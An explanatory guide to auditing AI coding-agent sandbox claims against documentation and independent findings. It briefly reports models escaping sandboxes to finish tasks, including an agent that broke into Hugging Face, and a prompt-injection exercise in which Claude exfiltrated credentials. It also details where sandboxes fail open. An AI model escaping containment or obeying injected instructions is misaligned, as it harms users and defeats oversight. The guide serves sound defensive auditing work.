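# Auditing vendor security claims about AI agent sandboxes against independent findings

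## What an agent sandbox is and what it is meant to stop

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools. It reads and edits project files, runs commands and fetches material from the internet, choosing each step based on the last. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor are examples. Related products called computer-use agents operate a screen with pointer and keyboard. Many of these products run on the developer's own machine under the developer's own account. Unless something prevents it, a command the agent runs can do anything the developer can, including reading saved passwords and deleting files unrelated to the project.

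A sandbox is a boundary that limits what a program can read, write or connect to. The host is the computer the program runs on, including everything on that computer outside the boundary, and the workspace is the folder in which the agent may work. Software outside the model enforces the boundary, whereas training a model to refuse harmful requests changes only what the model tends to do. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, argues that a well-behaved model can still run a dangerous command if nothing around it constrains the command, and that an attacker who has persuaded the model to take an action gains nothing if the system blocks it.

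### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer tells an agent that invoices show the wrong date and asks for a fix. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the agent first needs a network connection to send the request and, soon afterwards, pieces of the code. It then reads the project's README file, the source files that handle dates, the existing tests, and perhaps a bug report that a customer posted. It edits a file and runs the tests, using a test runner that executes whatever code the project contains. If a library is missing, a package manager downloads it from a public registry and may run an installation script that came with it. Finally, the agent records the change with git, the usual version control tool, and may push it to a server using the developer's credentials.

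A sandbox has to cover every step of a coding task, including the programs the agent runs. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Sandbox* says that git, package managers and test runners inherit the limits placed on the agent's commands. In a typical set-up, the agent can edit files and run tests inside the workspace without asking, but downloading a library requires network access, which needs either a standing rule or the developer's approval. The agent also takes in text and code written by strangers, in READMEs, bug reports and libraries.

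### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker. A user may, through malice or carelessness, ask the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and it expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected ways around restrictions. An outside attacker may attack the agent's software by conventional means or use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

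A real attack can fit more than one category. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Its routine steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials elsewhere. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had pasted in the attacker's instruction, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

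That is the argument for a boundary that holds whatever the agent's motive. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper presenting a sandbox for Apple computers, explicitly treats the agent as hostile, whatever made it so, in its threat model. A threat model states which attackers and failures a protection is meant to withstand. The user is harder to fit into one because, on a personal machine, the same person who might be careless can usually loosen the sandbox or switch it off, and a sandbox protects least against someone who can do that.

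### From approval prompts to sandboxes

The first defence Anthropic shipped with Claude Code was the approval prompt. The agent could read freely but needed the user's approval before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, the company saw approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported that, in its usage data, users approved about 93% of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

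A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of it too. Anthropic tested attention more directly in a controlled experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for its own product, which replaces manual review. The fall in refusals within a session is harder to explain by either of these factors, since the testers worked under the same conditions early and late.

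Independent researchers found something similar. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

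Inattention is only one reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports are in both groups.) In the invoice example, the developer likewise sees the name of a test runner and approves all the code it runs.

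With a sandbox, the user or the vendor sets the limits once, the agent works freely inside them, and the user is asked to approve only actions that go beyond them. Anthropic reports that approval prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% with the sandbox, and OpenAI also cites fewer prompts as a reason for the sandbox in Codex.

Classifiers can also replace prompts, and an auditor has to keep them separate from sandboxes. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a model-based classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands that the paid testers saw. Codex offers a comparable reviewer. A classifier will sometimes misjudge an action, whereas an operating system that denies access to a folder does so whatever the command looks like. A classifier's results are therefore weak evidence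 of how well a sandbox works.

### How many developers run one

Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people online for the October 2026 paper, and 68 of them used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were running their agents in a sandbox at the time, 7 had done so and stopped, and 35 never had. Of the 35, 21 had never considered using one.

The sample came from the author's professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech course forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore thinks that real use is probably well below 38%. But the figure may also be too low, because the survey asked about an "isolation environment" and the tools that current users named were mostly separate products or whole virtual machines. Seven of the 35 who answered "never" said the sandbox built into their agent was enough. If all seven had it switched on, the total would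 be 33 of 68, just under half. Codex, which 26 of the respondents used, applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, so others may have had one without counting it. The 38% figure is best read as a rough measure of how many security-minded developers take extra steps to isolate an agent.

### What each kind of boundary shares with the host

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Types of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

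In an operating-system process sandbox, the host's own kernel blocks requests that fall outside a policy. Macs use Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. On Linux, vendors combine several tools. Bubblewrap starts a program with a private view of the file system and, optionally, of the network. Landlock lets a process give up some of its own rights, such as access to files or the network, according to the kernel's documentation (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Seccomp filters system calls by type. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp to cut off the network. OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap, so descriptions of a sandbox need to be dated.

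These sandboxes start quickly and let the agent use the tools already on the machine. They also share the most with that machine, including its kernel and any files and local services that the policy does not hide. Coding agents constantly run programs nobody has seen in advance, and the developers of gVisor, a rival approach, say a reliable policy for such programs is very hard to write.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of processes and the network, but it shares the host's kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on one Linux server and found that the kernel version reported inside the container product matched the host's. Code in the container can therefore reach a kernel flaw that any ordinary program can trigger.

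gVisor puts a substitute in between. It is a kernel written as an ordinary program, in what engineers call user space, and it answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself. gVisor makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel underneath. The host's kernel is still there to attack, through a narrower opening, and the substitute's own correctness now matters a great deal. Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product.

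A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start faster. All they share with the host is the hypervisor, the physical hardware and any folder that someone has chosen to connect. An attacker who controls everything inside a virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor to harm the rest of the host.

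These designs run roughly from weak to strong, but that ranking is a poor guide to products. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked how many of fourteen system features linked to past kernel attacks a program could reach from inside each sandbox. It could reach five in gVisor, eleven in the container product, and seven, eleven and twelve in the three microVM products. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM success depends partly on the guest's own kernel. Even so, the three microVM products gave quite different results. Prasakis, who chose a microVM, declines to call it stronger than Seatbelt without first asking what the attacker is assumed to be able to do.

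No kind of boundary protects what the user puts inside it. Cohen and Fogel (2026) observe in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* that a microVM holding cloud credentials is hardly safer than a container holding the same ones. They were writing for Pillar Security, a firm that sells protection for agents.

### Files and network

File isolation limits which paths a program can read or change. Network isolation limits where it can connect, often by forcing traffic through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist of permitted ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the company's sandbox, argued that neither kind of isolation is enough without the other.

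If a sandbox limits file access but not the network, the agent cannot change anything outside the workspace, but it can read whatever the file rules leave readable, such as the SSH keys that log a developer in to other machines, and send it to a stranger. If the sandbox limits only the network, the agent has no forbidden route out at first, but it can change a start-up file or setting that another program later reads outside the sandbox, and that program has network access. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the setting that turns off file isolation in Claude Code.

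Read and write access also need separate attention. A product that confines writing to the workspace may still let the agent read the rest of the disk, which, as Cohen and Fogel point out, exposes credentials however strict the write rule is. Anything a command prints also goes to the model, over the one connection the agent cannot work without.

The network limit also protects outsiders. Prasakis cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

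### Advisories, CVEs and CVSS scores

When such a boundary fails in a released product, the first public record is usually an advisory, a notice that identifies the security flaw, the affected versions, and the version that fixes it. Either the vendor or the researcher who found the flaw may write one, and the two may describe the same flaw differently.

A CVE is an identifier, made up of a year and a number, for an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2025-59536 identifies a flaw in how earlier versions of Claude Code handled a project before the user had agreed to trust it. Readers can use the identifier to confirm that a vendor's notice and a researcher's report concern the same vulnerability.

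CVSS is a system for scoring the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Rashidi, who checked that flaw against the US National Vulnerability Database, gives it 8.8. A flaw's score can vary with the scorer and the CVSS version, so a score means little unless both are given.

A lack of published CVEs does not prove that a microVM engine is secure. One of the engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined had none, but they left it out of the CVE part of their ranking because they had found no academic study of it and its developers did no fuzzing. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program malformed input to make it fail.

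## Recording what each vendor promises

Before comparing a vendor's promise with researchers' findings, an auditor has to write down what the vendor promised and under which conditions. Each entry, called a claim record, contains the vendor's words, the page and its date, the product version, the settings the promise assumes, and any exceptions the vendor states. Technical documentation is the best source, since launch announcements tend to omit the conditions.

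### Filling in one record

Suppose the question is what a sandboxed command can read in Claude Code. Anthropic answers it in its guide to the sandbox, and a filled-in record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vendor's words | "read access to the entire computer, except certain denied directories" |
| Page | Anthropic's sandboxing guide for Claude Code, under "Filesystem isolation" |
| Date | Copy from October 2026 |
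| Version | None given; the guide mentions changes up to 2.1.285 |
| Settings | Sandbox switched on, with no extra rules about reading |
| Stated exceptions | Credential files stay readable unless the user lists them; Claude's own file-reading tool follows permission rules instead of the sandbox |

The settings line is the easiest to get wrong because "by default" can mean either the state of a fresh installation or the limits that apply once the sandbox is running. Anthropic describes a default limit on what Claude Code can read, but the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, so someone who installs Claude Code and changes nothing has no such limit. Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity need the same care.

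The auditor often has to work out which version a vendor's documentation covers. Anthropic's guide has no version number, but it describes a change in version 2.1.285, so the text is at least that recent.

Each record should hold one promise, because limits on reading, writing and network access can fail separately. If all three were recorded together as "the sandbox isolates the agent", a flaw in one would count against them all.

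Where the vendor doesn't address a point, the right entry is "not stated", even if the answer seems obvious. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains how to switch off a feature called tool sandboxing, which suggests that the feature is on by default, but it doesn't say so. That guess can go in a note beside the record, but nobody can fairly hold Google to it.

Two pages from the same vendor may also contradict each other. The September 2026 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* says that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. The November version of Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a mode called Auto-review, in which shell commands run in the sandbox without asking whenever possible, and Cursor's *LLM safety and controls* calls that mode the default. An auditor should record both statements, since Cursor is still answerable for the first while it remains published. The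 account of Auto-review is the better guide to what a new user gets, because it is more specific and Cursor's changelog supports it.

### Which sandbox, and when it is on

The current documentation varies in age. Anthropic's pages date from October and November 2026, and Cursor's main ones from November. Google's guide to Gemini CLI dates from August. OpenAI's fullest text on Codex, *Agent approvals & security*, dates from June.

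Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumer accounts on 18 June 2026 and points those users to Antigravity, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Business subscribers can still use Gemini CLI. The evidence for the Antigravity entries is weaker than for the rest because it is second-hand and may be out of date. It comes from users' reports and a passage of Google's documentation that the blogger DeepakNess quoted.

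WSL2, in the table, is a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

| Product | On by default? | Mechanism | What it covers | If it cannot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Mac: Seatbelt. Linux, WSL2: bubblewrap. Native Windows: none | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands run unsandboxed, unless a setting makes Claude Code exit |
| Codex, local | Yes, in the default permissions mode | Mac: Seatbelt. Linux, WSL2: bubblewrap and seccomp. Windows: a native sandbox | Codex's file operations, the commands it starts and their child programs | Linux: a bundled helper replaces missing bubblewrap, with a warning; the next step is not stated |
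| Codex cloud | Yes | Container on OpenAI's machines | The agent's whole environment | Not stated |
| Cursor | Yes, in Auto-review | Mac: Seatbelt. Linux: Landlock and seccomp (July text). Windows: through WSL2 | Shell commands that can work within the limits | Approval prompt or classifier, depending on the page |
| Gemini CLI | No; not stated for tool sandboxing | User's choice of Seatbelt, Docker or Podman container, gVisor, LXC container or native Windows sandbox | The whole program, or single tools under tool sandboxing | Not stated |
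| Antigravity (second-hand) | No | Mac: Seatbelt. Linux: "coming soon" | Terminal commands | Not stated |

These products differ most in what their sandboxes cover. In Claude Code, the model's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules. Local MCP servers, add-on programs that give the agent more tools, run with the user's full access. So do command hooks, scripts that run at set points in a session. Google's main sandbox, by contrast, can contain all of Gemini CLI.

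Anthropic also offers wider boundaries as separate arrangements. Its November comparison of them includes containers, virtual machines, and a "sandbox runtime", still a research preview, which wraps the entire Claude Code process. It also includes cloud sessions, in which the agent works in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. In these sessions, one proxy applies a default allowlist and another keeps the user's GitHub token out of the agent's reach. Anthropic states in the same comparison that the built-in sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. A record about "Claude Code's sandbox" therefore has to specify which arrangement it concerns, or a critic may blame one for the limits of another.

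A protection fails open if work continues without it and fails closed if work stops. Claude Code's sandbox fails open unless the user changes a setting. For example, if a Linux user turns on the sandbox but doesn't have bubblewrap installed, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. Administrators can require the sandbox, which makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable, as it is on native Windows.

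For Codex on Linux, OpenAI promises a startup warning when bubblewrap is missing or when the bundled helper cannot create the isolation it needs. The promise does not cover whether Codex then runs commands anyway, asks first or refuses.

Cursor describes two fallbacks for when its sandbox is unavailable. A July 2026 copy of Cursor's *Run Modes* says that Cursor asks for approval on Linux machines whose kernel does not meet the sandbox's requirements. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, the post that introduced the mode, says that commands go straight to the classifier on platforms with no sandbox. The two may describe different situations, but a person and a classifier are different safeguards, and recording only "falls back safely" would lose that distinction.

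GitHub's 2025 documentation described Copilot's cloud agent as running on a temporary machine through GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, with a firewall on by default. The firewall covered programs that the agent started from its shell, but not MCP servers or the set-up steps that run before the agent begins, and GitHub warned that a sophisticated attack might get around it. An auditor should record these as 2025 claims and check the current documentation before judging a later version. Copilot agents that run in an editor on the developer's own machine need separate records because a firewall around GitHub's machines doesn't protect the developer's.

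### What a command may read, write and reach

These are the limits that apply once the sandbox is running, with no changes to its settings.

| Product | Read | Write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nearly the whole computer, credential files included | Workspace, a temporary folder and folders the user adds, minus protected paths | No site until the user or, in auto mode, a classifier approves it |
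| Codex, local | No limit stated; users can close named paths | Workspace and temporary folders, minus protected paths | None without approval |
| Codex cloud | Nothing on the user's computer | Nothing on the user's computer | None while the agent works; available during set-up |
| Cursor | Files inside and outside the workspace, unless the user hides them | Workspace and temporary folders, minus protected paths | Cursor's built-in list of domains |
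| Gemini CLI, Seatbelt | Broad | Project folder | Open |
| Gemini CLI, container | Project folder and any folder the user connects | Project folder; connected folders are read-only unless the user says otherwise | Not stated |
| Antigravity (second-hand) | Users report that it blocks files listed in .gitignore | Not stated | None |

No local process sandbox with a clearly documented read rule limits reading to the workspace by default. Cursor added a setting that does this in version 3.23, on 1 October 2026. When it is on, the agent needs approval to read outside the workspace, and sandboxed commands on Mac and Linux can read only the workspace, an allowlist and the system files that common tools need. Claude Code has a comparable setting. Both are off by default, so neither belongs in a record of default behavior.

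Google's guide to Gemini CLI is harder to record because file access depends on the sandboxing method. Google lists limiting file access to the project directory among the benefits of sandboxing, and elsewhere writes that by default the sandbox has access only to the current workspace. That fits a container, which can access only the folders connected to it, but Google says in the same guide that Seatbelt's default profile on Macs allows broad file reads. An auditor who copied the general claim without the method would attribute to Google a promise about Macs that its own guide contradicts.

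All three vendors with detailed write rules also close certain paths inside the workspace. These are mostly files that another program will later load or run outside the sandbox. The lists differ in ways that matter to a developer:

- Codex makes the whole .git folder read-only, along with its own .codex and .agents folders where they exist. Git writes to its folder whenever it records a change, so the last step of the invoice fix should need approval.
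- Claude Code protects git's hooks and configuration but leaves the rest of that folder writable. It also protects its own settings and the folders that hold its skills, agents and commands.
- Cursor protects similar git files and its own settings files. But Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists the folders for rules, commands, skills and agents as writable.

Cursor says its sandbox blocks network access by default, then opens it according to the chosen network mode. The default mode adds a built-in allowlist of 98 entries, most of them package registries and sites for developer tools, but also github.com, google.com and every address under googleapis.com. The *sandbox.json reference* gives an empty allowlist as the default, which is correct for the user's own file because the built-in list comes from the separate mode setting. Anyone who read only the reference would record a much stricter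 promise than Cursor makes.

Codex has the stricter default, with network access for commands turned off. If the user turns it on and changes nothing else, commands can connect anywhere. A separate feature, also off by default, restricts that traffic to permitted destinations. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines whether commands can connect to hosts outside the user's list. The mode that bypasses permission prompts allows these connections unless a stricter setting is on, even though the command still runs in the sandbox.

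None of these entries covers the agent's own web tools. The sandbox's domain list doesn't apply to Claude Code's page-fetching tool. Codex searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, unless the user chooses live search or full access. An agent can therefore still read text written by strangers when its commands have no network access.

For Antigravity, *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents* says the command-line version's sandbox, once switched on, blocks internet access by default. The read entry comes from a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*. The user who posted it found that the Mac sandbox blocked every file excluded by the project's .gitignore, and took this as a way of hiding credentials. That may well be right, but it is the user's interpretation, not a promise by Google.

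### The exceptions vendors state

Every local product that documents its sandbox in detail has a way for a command to leave the sandbox or gain wider access, because some ordinary tools do not work inside it. The important detail to record is who decides whether a command may do this.

In Claude Code, the model may retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the command. In the mode that bypasses permissions, there is no review. A user's rule allowing a command also allows the model to retry it outside the sandbox. One setting turns off these retries, but the user can still name commands that always run outside the sandbox.

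Cursor's Auto-review also lets the agent rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox if the classifier allows it. Codex sends such requests to the user unless the user has turned on its automatic reviewer, and it also accepts rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI shows the user which extra permissions a command needs, and the user approves them for that run only. So "asks before leaving the sandbox" is a fair summary for Gemini CLI and for Codex with its default settings, but not for Claude Code in auto mode or Cursor in its recommended mode.

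Each product also has a setting that removes or avoids the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes "danger-full-access" as removing the local restrictions, and Cursor's "Run Everything" has no sandbox. A report of harm in one of these modes is evidence about how people use the product, not evidence that the sandbox failed.

Codex cloud works in two phases, a set-up phase and an agent phase. During set-up, the container can use the network to install the project's dependencies, and it holds any secrets the user has configured for the environment, such as a password for a private package registry. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent phase starts, and that phase runs offline unless the user enables internet access. If a hidden instruction takes over the agent, it should therefore have no access to the secrets and no way to send them out.

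That promise is narrower than "the agent never sees credentials". It covers only secrets configured through OpenAI's system, not a key left in the project's code. It also doesn't protect against a malicious installation script, because the secrets and the network are both available during set-up. OpenAI does not claim to cover either case. A careful record would quote the condition about configured secrets and name the phase to which the promise applies.

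General disclaimers are worth recording but deserve little weight, because they could apply to any flaw. Anthropic, for example, warns that its sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", and Google warns that sandboxing does not eliminate all risks. Exceptions that name a specific tool, path or setting deserve more weight, because a reader could have acted on them.

### Versions, dates and edited pages

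Claude Code changes so quickly that two people using it in the same month could have different sandbox boundaries. Before version 2.1.284, its proxy connected to any address an allowed hostname resolved to. It now refuses hostnames that resolve only to local addresses, such as those of services on the user's own machine. Before 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had disabled it in personal settings. An auditor should therefore judge a flaw in version 2.1.280 by what Anthropic promised for that version, not by later documentation.

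Mechanisms also change. Codex moved its Linux sandbox to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and dropped support for WSL1 in the same release, which is consistent with Willison finding Landlock in 2025. Cloud products rarely show users a version number, so the date is usually the only way to identify which version a promise applied to.

Vendors can edit documentation without notice, so an auditor should save each page on the day of reading it. To check an older claim, auditors usually find archived copies from before and after the relevant date, for instance in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and attach both to the record. If the copies differ, the page was edited sometime between the two captures. Changelogs and independent logs of documentation changes can narrow down when.

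A May 2026 copy of Cursor's *Terminal* describes a mode called Run in Sandbox. When a sandboxed command failed, the user chose whether to skip it, run it without restrictions or always allow it. By November, a classifier could approve the rerun in the recommended mode. According to Cursor's changelog, that mode arrived with version 3.6 on 29 May. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a third-party log, did not record the new Run Modes page and the matching edits to older pages until 23 June. For about three and a half weeks, the documentation may have described modes that the newest version had already replaced, so a genuine copy from mid-June could mislead readers about version 3.6.

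Archived copies can also mislead by leaving things out. The July copy of *Run Modes* has the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". The November copy lacks that heading but keeps the text under it, which warns that the classifier can make mistakes in both directions. At least three other headings are also missing from the November copy while their text remains, including one about user identities on Linux and one about cloud agents. The Linux set-up instructions are missing too. The missing "security boundary" heading therefore doesn't show that Cursor withdrew a warning.

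More likely, the two copies preserve different formats of the page, and one lost some headings and everything behind a tab. An auditor should compare copies in the same format and check the live page before alleging a deletion. In September, *Agent Security* still described the run modes as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

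## Comparing announcements with the documentation

When Anthropic announced the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025, it wrote that file isolation "ensures that Claude can only access or modify specific directories". A year later, in its guide to the same sandbox, Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary" and that it covers only shell commands. Someone who read only the announcement would expect much more protection than the guide describes.

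Claude Code changed a great deal in that year, so the two statements alone don't show that the announcement was wrong when it came out. A fairer comparison is with a copy of the guide from 17 November 2025, four weeks after the launch, in which Anthropic already gave the default as "Read access to the entire computer, except certain denied directories". Accessing a file normally includes reading it, so the announcement overstated the limits on reading almost from the start. Its description of the limits on changing files matched the guide.

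Below the broad sentence in the announcement, Anthropic explained more narrowly that it was sandboxing the bash tool, through which Claude runs shell commands, and that the file limits worked by "blocking the modification of any files outside" the working directory. An auditor should quote both passages.

It also matters which copy of the announcement is used. One on claude.com, dated 8 October 2025, still has unfinished edits, including a placeholder that reads "[XXX]", and lacks a figure that appears in the published post. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code*, a news report from November 2025, quotes the sentence about directories and a matching one about approved servers, which is good evidence that both remained after editing.

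Other vendors' statements show similar gaps. Sorting these gaps by kind helps because the auditor goes to a different line of the claim record for each kind.

### Stronger verbs

"Ensures" and "prevents" describe a protection that never fails. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that network isolation "prevents a prompt-injected Claude from leaking sensitive information". *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic's November 2026 comparison of isolation options, says that isolation "reduces the impact of a breach, but it does not eliminate risk". It adds that any option with network access can still leak data the agent can read.

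Documentation is not always more cautious than announcements. In the November 2025 guide, Anthropic listed as a benefit of the sandbox that an attacker "Cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". Later on the same page, it warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com might let data out, and that in some cases an attacker could bypass the network filter.

Strong wording matters when it changes what a reader does. The claude.com copy of the announcement includes the promise that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". According to the November guide, a sandboxed command could read those keys by default, so the network filter was the main obstacle to stealing them. A developer who believed the promise had no reason to add a rule blocking access to the folder that holds the keys, but might have added one if the wording had been "reduces" rather than "can't".

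On a page updated on 18 May 2026, Google describes its hosted Antigravity agent as working inside "a secure, isolated Linux sandbox hosted by Google". An auditor can check "Linux" and "hosted by Google", but needs the fuller documentation that Google links to in order to check "secure" and "isolated", because Google doesn't specify here what the sandbox keeps apart.

### Wider subjects

The promise in the announcement is about "Claude", but Anthropic writes in the opening paragraph of the October 2026 guide, "The sandbox covers shell commands only." Claude's own tool for reading files is outside the sandbox.

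Some users seem to take the wider meaning. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, guidance updated on 31 August 2026, warns that the "most common mistake is assuming the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads". The university gives no count, so "most common" is its own judgment, but it thought the mistake likely enough to warn about it near the top of the page.

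Anthropic's guide, *Sandboxing*, once encouraged the same mistake. In a copy from 26 May 2026, the company wrote that the operating system's limits apply to all the programs a command starts, "not just Claude's file tools". That implies that the file tools are inside the sandbox, but Anthropic explained at the end of the same page that they are not.

OpenAI tells Codex users they are trusting that "the agent is operating inside enforced limits". The phrase "the agent" is much closer to the truth for Codex than it would be for Claude Code, because the Codex sandbox covers the agent's file operations as well as its commands.

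### Omitted defaults

In its May 2026 overview of how it contains Claude, Anthropic wrote that the Claude Code sandbox allows reads and allows writes inside the workspace, and that the network "is denied by default". The passage doesn't mention that these rules apply only once the user has turned the sandbox on. A careful reader could have inferred that it was off by default from the launch announcement, which included instructions for starting it. OpenAI gives the equivalent information for Codex in one sentence: "Codex applies sandboxing automatically when you use the default permissions mode."

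Announcements also tend to leave out what happens when the sandbox is unavailable. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the 2025 post that introduced the feature in version 2.0, described a fallback for AI models that did not yet support sandboxing, but did not cover a sandbox that fails to start. In the forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, a Mac user running a February 2026 build of Cursor's command-line program reported seeing that message every time, although the sandbox seemed to work in the editor. One reply explained that the user could still approve commands, "just without full sandbox isolation". Cursor did at least display a message, so these users knew they had lost the protection.

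### Modes named for security

A setting's name can imply more protection than its documentation describes. In its October 2026 guide, Anthropic calls one Claude Code setting "Strict sandbox mode", but the setting only stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Commands the user has excluded still run outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, all commands do, unless the user has changed a second setting. Anthropic states both conditions next to the setting's description, so the name misleads only people who don't read beyond it.

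The security news site CyberScoop describes "secure mode" in Google's Antigravity as Google's highest security setting for its agents. Researchers bypassed it through a flaw that Google has since fixed. Secondary accounts differ on how the mode restricts network access. CyberScoop reports that it "throttles" access, while BestHub's *How Google Antigravity’s New Terminal Sandbox Stops AI Agents from Deleting Files* reports that it disables access by default. Slowing traffic is a very different protection from blocking it, and the name "secure mode" could describe either.

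### Borrowed reputations

In the version 2.0 post, Cursor wrote that its Mac sandbox used Seatbelt, which "also underlies the sandboxing used by Chrome". Chrome's use of Seatbelt is relevant because a mechanism that has protected a major browser for years has had more scrutiny than anything a start-up could write in a few months. But Seatbelt enforces whatever policy a vendor gives it, so its use in Chrome doesn't show whether Cursor's policy of letting commands read the user's file system was a good choice.

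In its May 2026 overview, Anthropic reported that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable across its products, while an allowlist proxy it had built itself had failed. It concluded more generally that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself. An auditor who finds a well-known technology in an announcement should therefore ask which parts the vendor added around it and look for evidence on those parts.

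Open source code can similarly lend a product credibility. Anthropic wrote in the same overview that it had released the code of its sandbox runtime, "so the boundary is auditable". Outsiders can inspect how the runtime confines a command, but Anthropic also wrote that a separate process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Inspecting only the runtime would miss mistakes in that decision.

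### What the 84% and 40% figures measured

Anthropic and Cursor each published a percentage in support of their sandboxes, and it is easy to read both as measures of safety.

Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts. A Japanese translation of its announcement attributes the figure to internal use, so it probably describes Anthropic's own staff, who may work quite differently from its customers. Anthropic left out that qualification when it repeated the figure in May 2026. Cursor reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, published on 18 February 2026, that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

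Both figures measure interruptions rather than attacks that a sandbox stopped. Anthropic's figure covers requests for permission and Cursor's covers how often an agent stops, so Anthropic's larger number doesn't mean that it has the better sandbox. Cursor's comparison is also weaker if users chose whether to run the sandbox, because the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Prompts and protection need separate measures because a Claude Code user can considerably change the number of prompts without changing the sandbox boundary. According to the October 2026 guide, Anthropic offers two sandbox modes with identical limits on files and the network. One runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, while the other keeps the usual prompts.

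A weaker sandbox could produce a better figure. If Anthropic allowed every internet domain in advance, users would see fewer network prompts but have less protection, and removing all prompts without providing a sandbox would produce a figure of 100%.

An 84% drop in permission prompts may improve security indirectly, because a developer who sees 16 prompts instead of 100 may pay more attention to each one. This is plausible because paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command less often as a session went on. But the 84% figure measures only the drop in prompts. Showing a security benefit would require testing whether people using the sandbox refuse more of the dangerous requests that still reach them.

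Cursor's account of the benefit also changed. In the version 2.0 post, Cursor wrote that sandboxing "maintains the existing level of security" while reducing interruptions. In the subtitle of the February post, Cursor gave the aim as reducing interruptions "while improving security". Both could be true, since Cursor had extended the sandbox to more systems by then, and a sandbox may be safer than a loose allowlist but no safer than careful approval of every command. The 40% figure does not help decide between them.

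### The case for the vendors

Announcements have to be short, and their readers mostly want to learn what a feature is for. Anthropic linked its announcement to a technical account of its security model. Cursor listed several limits in its announcement, including that commands could read the file system, some models did not support sandboxing, and Team and Enterprise customers did not have the update yet. Cursor's mention of Chrome appears alongside a fair description of the product.

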